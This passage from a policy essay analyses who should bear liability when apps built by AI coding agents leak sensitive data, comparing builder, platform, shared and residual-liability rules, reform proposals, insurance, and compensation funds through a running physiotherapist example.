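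With the check in place, an audit would lower the chance of a leak only from 2% to 1%. That would reduce the expected harm by $1,000, which no longer justifies the audit's $2,000 cost. The builder should still get an audit if a leak could do $500,000 of harm, because it would then reduce the expected harm by $5,000. The more security work a platform does automatically, the fewer builders need to hire an expert.

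Even without new liability, customers would have reason to pay for such checks if they knew the checks worked. This one costs $20 and saves even the builder with $10,000 an expected $300. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) assumes in its economic model that buyers can see how safe a product is, but a builder who can't read code cannot.

Builders may refuse to pay for more expensive checks even when those checks would prevent more harm than they cost. Suppose the platform could run a $300 check on apps with sensitive records and lower the chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. That prevents $1,000 of expected harm but saves the builder only $100, because her patients get most of the benefit. She would refuse to pay for the check even if she fully understood it. A platform that had to pay for leaks would still have a reason to run it.

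These results depend on the invented prices, but the real differences support the same conclusion. Platforms already run quick scans for free. In the replay by Deng and colleagues, security instructions in the agent harness more than halved the number of recurring flaws.

### How to divide one loss

The best argument for making the builder pay is that she decided to publish. She chose to collect diaries, she knows how sensitive they are, and she keeps the income. If somebody else always paid, she would have less reason to leave out data she doesn't need or to heed a warning. Hay and Spier support this position for users who can pay. In their model, making only those users liable produces the best result, because they take care, demand safe products and buy only what is worth its full cost.

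Many builders can't afford to pay for the harm their software causes, and they can't judge the software themselves. Oxford Political Review calls it "legally coherent but technically incoherent" to hold people responsible for checking AI code, because reading the code defeats the purpose of vibe coding. This objection applies to flaws that a builder had no practical way to notice, but it is too broad, since she can still hire someone to check the code or collect less data.

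The case for making the platform pay is that its agent writes the code, it can examine every app, and it can spread the cost over all its customers. The main objection is that the platform doesn't control what people build. Customers might also ignore its warnings if it always paid in full, because they would have nothing to lose.

A third position is to share the loss according to how much control each party had. The security specialist Bruce Schneier has favoured this for software since 2003. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) compares a hacked system to a restaurant poisoning, where courts already work out what part suppliers, cooks and refrigeration played. Restaurants are not excused from all responsibility just because they cannot prevent every case.

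Hay and Spier propose a rule called residual-manufacturer liability for users with little money. The user pays first, and the manufacturer covers whatever the user can't. The table applies the four rules to a $100,000 leak. The builder owns $10,000, and a jury has found her 30% at fault and the platform 70%.

| Rule | Builder pays | Platform pays | Patients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder alone is liable | $10,000 | Nothing | $90,000 |
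| Each owes only its share of the fault | $10,000 of the $30,000 she owes | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Builder pays first, platform covers the rest | $10,000 | $90,000 | Nothing |
| Platform alone is liable | Nothing | $100,000 | Nothing |

Residual liability compensates the patients fully and still gives the builder some reason to be careful. It works least well when the platform did nothing wrong, for example when the builder deliberately made the diaries public. A legislature could limit the platform's liability to flaws that its agent introduced or that its checks should have caught. Patients would then bear any losses from the builder's own choices that she couldn't pay for, unless she had insurance.

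Hay and Spier also show that the rule can be worse than making users alone liable. If the manufacturer can't tell dangerous customers from safe ones, it raises the price for everyone. When the safe customers are more sensitive to price, they leave and the dangerous ones stay.

In the running example, the platform's expected bill is 2% of $90,000, or $1,800 for each dangerous app. Spread over 100 apps, that is $18 each. The choir would pay $18 towards the risk created by the physiotherapist's diary and might give up its app, while the physiotherapist would hardly notice the cost.

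But a platform that builds and hosts an app knows far more about its customers than a lawnmower company does. It can see whether a database contains health notes or song titles, so it could charge the physiotherapist the $1,800 and the choir almost nothing. At that price she might go back to a paper diary, which would be the right outcome if the app is worth less to her and her patients than the harm it risks.

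### Toolmaker or contractor

Platforms can reply that a hammer manufacturer doesn't pay when a customer's shed collapses, because the customer decided where and how to build it and whom to let inside. If toolmakers had to pay whenever something built with their tools failed, hammers would cost more and careful carpenters would subsidise careless ones.

Courts do treat toolmakers roughly this way. Hay and Spier note that courts have traditionally refused to hold a manufacturer liable when a product worked as designed and its user injured someone. Courts make an exception for malfunctions, so a pedestrian may recover from a carmaker if the brakes failed and the driver wasn't at fault.

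Comparing the platform to a toolmaker doesn't clear it completely. If a physiotherapist tells the agent to open her appointment diary to everyone and it obeys, the comparison holds, because the agent did what she told it to do. But if she asks for a login page and gets one that accepts any password, the tool itself is faulty.

For most of the work, however, a platform resembles the contractor whom a customer pays to put up the shed.

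| | Hammer manufacturer | Building contractor | Platform that builds and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides how to build it | No | Often | Mostly |
| Can inspect the result before anyone uses it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can repair or close it later | No | Only if the owner agrees | Yes |
| Knows who will use it | No | Usually | Sometimes, from the request and the data |
| Promises a sound result | No | Usually | Its contract usually says no |
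| Earns | The price of a hammer | The price of a shed | A subscription, or nothing on a free plan |

The last two rows best support the platform's case. A contractor visits the site and charges enough to cover careful work, whereas a customer may pay a platform $25 a month for any number of apps. But the price is low because an agent works cheaply, which is no reason for a stranger to accept a dangerous result. A contractor is still responsible to a passer-by even if the contract with the owner says the roof might fall.

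Hosting adds a duty that contractors don't usually have. Musser points out that courts rarely make manufacturers guard against other people's crimes. In *Elsroth v Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a judge refused to hold the company responsible after someone had poisoned its capsules. Landlords, however, can owe tenants protection against foreseeable crime because they control the building. A platform that hosts the diary has similar control, while one that hands over the code and leaves the physiotherapist to run it with Supabase is more like a contractor who has finished the job and left.

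An agent that people run on their own computers is more like a hammer, since its maker may never see the finished app. But the agent still does far more of the design than any hand tool does.

### Liability for exploited vulnerabilities

American reformers mostly want to make companies pay when hackers exploit flaws in their software. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2019 to plan a response to cyber threats, drafted such a law in 2020. According to Musser, a company would meet its duty if it released a fix within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Victims could claim for injuries, damaged property and financial losses above $75,000. The draft also capped damages at 15% of the company's annual revenue, apparently for each lawsuit.

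Anna would get nothing for a leak under this proposal. If 300 patients shared the $100,000 loss equally, each would lose about $333. A patient injured after a hacker deleted the diaries could claim, but only if the company had known about the flaw for more than 90 days. The draft covers "final goods assemblers", which might include the physiotherapist. If she had $80,000 in revenue, one lawsuit could then cost her at most $12,000, but several patients might each sue.

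Musser objects that the focus on hackers is arbitrary. These proposals would not have applied when CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, because no hacker was involved. Similarly, they might make the company liable if a stranger deletes the physiotherapist's database through a missing access rule, but they would not if the AI agent deletes it by mistake, as happened to Jason Lemkin.

He also fears that a deadline for security fixes would lead companies to rush out updates that break their customers' software. A builder is particularly vulnerable because she can't repair a booking page that such an update breaks.

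Some reformers would go further and allow claims over vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, rejects this because people would search for flaws just to sue over them. They would find flaws quickly in vibe-coded apps, since 91% of the ones Deng and colleagues audited had at least one.

### Dempsey's minimum standard and safe harbour

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes a minimum standard that bars known mistakes from any product, and a "safe harbour" that protects developers who follow good practices. Pell and Dempsey (2024) discuss the plan's three parts in an interview, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*.

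1. CISA would select perhaps two dozen to a hundred mistakes from a public list of 934 software weaknesses. A developer whose product contained one, such as a default password, would be liable almost automatically for the harm it caused.
2. For other flaws, a court would ask whether the developer had rejected a reasonable alternative design.
3. A developer that had used sound methods, such as automated code analysis and testing with random inputs, would not be liable for hard-to-find flaws above the floor.

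The minimum standard should clearly prohibit a login page that accepts any password. A database table without access rules is harder to classify, because some tables, such as price lists, are meant to be public. CISA could ban publicly readable tables unless someone has deliberately marked them as public.

The plan would help the physiotherapist if "developer" meant the platform. If it meant her, she would be liable for elementary mistakes that she couldn't see, and she could use the safe harbour only by paying a professional to do the testing. A law based on this plan would have to specify which of them is the developer. That question did not arise when the company selling the software had also written it.

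Anna's position is weaker. Dempsey is mainly considering lawsuits between businesses, because business users bear most of the losses. Before Anna could claim for a leak, Congress would also have to relax the economic loss rule, a change he supports. And if a platform used sound methods but missed a subtle flaw, the safe harbour would protect it, and she could claim only against the physiotherapist.

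There is also a dispute over whether anyone can define sound methods precisely enough. Dempsey complains that NIST's guidelines let each developer decide which practices are "appropriate". Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, argues more broadly that NIST's recent frameworks disavow concrete measures and can't support a shield from liability. Sound methods may be easier to define for app builders than for software in general. Their apps resemble one another, with a login, a database and some pages, so a regulator could require the platform to test whether a signed-out visitor or another user can read private rows in the database.

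### Musser's malpractice duty

Musser would treat software developers more like doctors or accountants. Clients can't judge a professional's work, so the law imposes a duty of care on top of the contract, and courts are suspicious of terms that disclaim it. The comparison fits the physiotherapist even better than the ordinary software buyers he has in mind. Under his approach, she could argue that the platform fell below professional standards and try to recover more than twelve months' fees.

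The duty would extend only to clients and a few people close to the contract. Musser wants this limit because one coding mistake can harm millions of strangers, and no company could insure against all their losses. An outsider like Anna would need to show three things:

- the platform had a financial interest in the work;
- she belonged to a limited group whom the work was meant to benefit;
- she lost money by relying on it in a dealing that the platform intended to influence.

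The physiotherapist stated in her request that the app was for her patients. But only the agent read the request, and the company probably did not intend to influence anything Anna did.

Musser accepts that some victims would have no claim against the developer. He expects the developer to stay careful anyway, because a business that suffers a breach usually loses far more than any one of its customers and can sue the developer for that loss. This reasoning works for a large retailer, but the physiotherapist can pay her patients only $10,000 of the $100,000 she owes them. If she can recover from the platform only what she has paid, the platform also owes only $10,000, and her judgment-proof problem limits the platform's liability too.

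Letting patients directly enforce her claim against the platform would solve this without creating a duty to everyone. They could collect whatever the platform owed her for the harm to them, including the part she couldn't pay.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could pay patients even when the builder can't. *Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) describes the two main products. Technology companies buy errors-and-omissions cover, which pays claims over mistakes in their products and services but seldom covers injuries. Other businesses buy cyber insurance, which pays for incident response, lost income and ransoms, and for defending and settling claims.

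A physiotherapist with a cyber policy might therefore be covered if her diaries leak. If a patient is hurt after the diaries disappear, any insurance payout would have to come from a different policy, such as the physiotherapist's professional or general liability cover.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from those other policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for professional and directors' liability policies. An insurer with such a clause could refuse a claim over the diary on the grounds that an AI wrote the code. The physiotherapist could reply that the app itself contains no AI, and the outcome would depend on the exclusion's exact wording.

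Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London have backed a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays claims when an AI tool performs below an agreed level. A platform might buy this policy for its agent, but it would not pay out if the agent wrote insecure code at its usual rate, because the agent's performance would not have fallen below that level.

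After paying a claim, an insurer can often take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. Woods wants to encourage this, because insurers have lawyers, money and data from many incidents. An insurer with thousands of builders as customers could find out which platform's apps leak most, which no builder can discover alone.

Platforms' contracts make it hard for insurers to recover what they pay out. After hackers exploited file-transfer software made by Accellion, an insurer sought about $2.4 million from the company for a customer's ransom and expenses. Accellion argued that its contract limited the claim to the customer's fees, about $42,000, and the case ended without any payment. An insurer that paid the physiotherapist's patients would face the same kind of limit, possibly just $300. Woods proposes to cancel contract terms that stop insurers from suing, but that would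 achieve little unless legislators also overrode the limits on how much insurers can recover.

#### Compulsory cover and compensation funds

A legislature could require liability insurance for apps that hold sensitive data, as most countries do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such a requirement can improve people's decisions about whether to take up a risky activity. It also tends to make them more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, but it weakens their incentive to be careful if insurers can't.

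In the running example, a fair premium is $5,000 without the audit and $1,000 with it. A builder who has to insure will buy the $2,000 audit if the insurer gives her the discount, because she saves $2,000 overall. If the insurer can't tell whether she had an audit, it charges the same either way and she won't buy one. Shavell (2005) adds that insurance requirements make it easier for victims to collect, whether or not the requirements improve safety.

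Compulsory insurance may exclude people with few assets from worthwhile activities. An insurer that couldn't distinguish a choir's app from a clinic's would also overcharge the choir. A platform could reduce both problems by buying one policy for all the apps it hosts. It already has the scan results and knows what the databases contain, so its insurer could set a price without inspecting each builder.

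A compensation fund would go further and pay affected people without a lawsuit. Platforms could finance it with a levy on each live app. Anna would not have to find out who wrote the faulty rule, and the husband would not need a contract with anyone. But a flat levy gives a careless platform no reason to improve, so the levy would have to rise with the number of leaks from its apps. The fund would also need rules about proof and payment for people who suffered only worry.

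The closest American precedent is nuclear power. *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) explains that reactor operators must buy the maximum available insurance and may not contest fault after an accident. The government covers losses above that amount, and all operators contribute afterwards. Musser doubts that this would work for software, because the industry is too varied to share the cost. App-building platforms are much more alike than software companies in general, so a fund limited to them would be easier to run.

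### Innovation

Platforms and their supporters warn that liability would make cheap app building impossible. Musser's article gives the most careful version of this concern. Copies of a program are identical, so one flaw can harm every user at once. The financial losses then spread to people the developer has never heard of, and a single judgment could bankrupt a company that many others depend on.

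The first of these dangers is smaller for AI-built apps than for CrowdStrike's update. An agent writes a different program for each builder, so a flaw in one app may be absent from the next. But a shared default or a repeated password can expose thousands of apps at once, and a script can find those apps quickly.

Capping the total is difficult. Musser calculates that if a 15% cap applied separately to each claimant, 425 large corporate customers could still claim 6,375% of a company's annual revenue. If it applied to all claimants together, the first to win in court could take the full capped amount. He suggests letting a company that faces ruin move every claim into one class action with a limited fund. That would suit the patients, because a $333 claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A ban on class actions would protect platforms more simply but leave patients with almost no way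 to sue.

If a platform can't charge enough to cover the harm from its apps, the apps may do more harm than good, and a cap makes the people whose data they store bear some of that harm. Supporters of a cap therefore need to show that the apps benefit people other than the platform and its customers. Some apps probably do, since patients gain from easier booking.

Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, considers lawsuits the wrong way to improve software. He prefers to build on federal purchasing rules and make companies disclose how they develop software. The White House has since withdrawn the general attestation requirement, which leaves his proposal less to build on. Pugh, interviewed in R Street Institute's *Software liability*, worries that people would exploit a badly designed law for money. He had helped draft a New Jersey bill that would have protected companies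 whose security reasonably conformed to industry standards.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, so he wants regulation as well as liability. A platform liable only for flaws it knew about might scan less. Making it liable for flaws a reasonable scan would have found, too, would remove that incentive.

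### Open-source software and competition

Hardly anyone wants volunteers to pay for mistakes in code they give away. Hamin, Brackett and colleagues (2024), in *Design questions in the software liability debate*, surveyed 123 articles on software liability, and Musser reports that none supported making open-source developers liable. A volunteer whose package is used in the physiotherapist's app earns nothing from the app and doesn't know it exists. The platform, whose agent chose the package, can check it for known flaws and replace it.

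Open-source agents that builders run on their own computers are a harder case. If commercial platforms had to charge for the risk, some builders would switch to free agents. There might then be no platform to check their apps and nobody but the builder to sue. Rules that apply when an app goes live, such as compulsory insurance for apps that handle health data, would apply to both groups of builders.

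Holding platforms liable might reduce competition, because only large ones could afford lawyers, audits and insurance. A small platform could also be judgment-proof, and so have the same weak incentives as its customers. If it went bankrupt after a large judgment, the apps it hosted might go offline, and patients who had nothing to do with the leak would lose their diaries.

Liability could also help a newcomer with good security. Atlantic Council (2022) argued that it would make up for buyers' lack of information about which software is safe. A platform that spends more on security has trouble proving it to people who can't read code, so a cheaper, less careful rival can take its customers. If the careless platform had to pay for leaks, it would have to raise its prices. A high fixed insurance requirement would still burden newcomers, but a legislature could protect them by making the required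 cover grow with the number of live apps that hold personal data.
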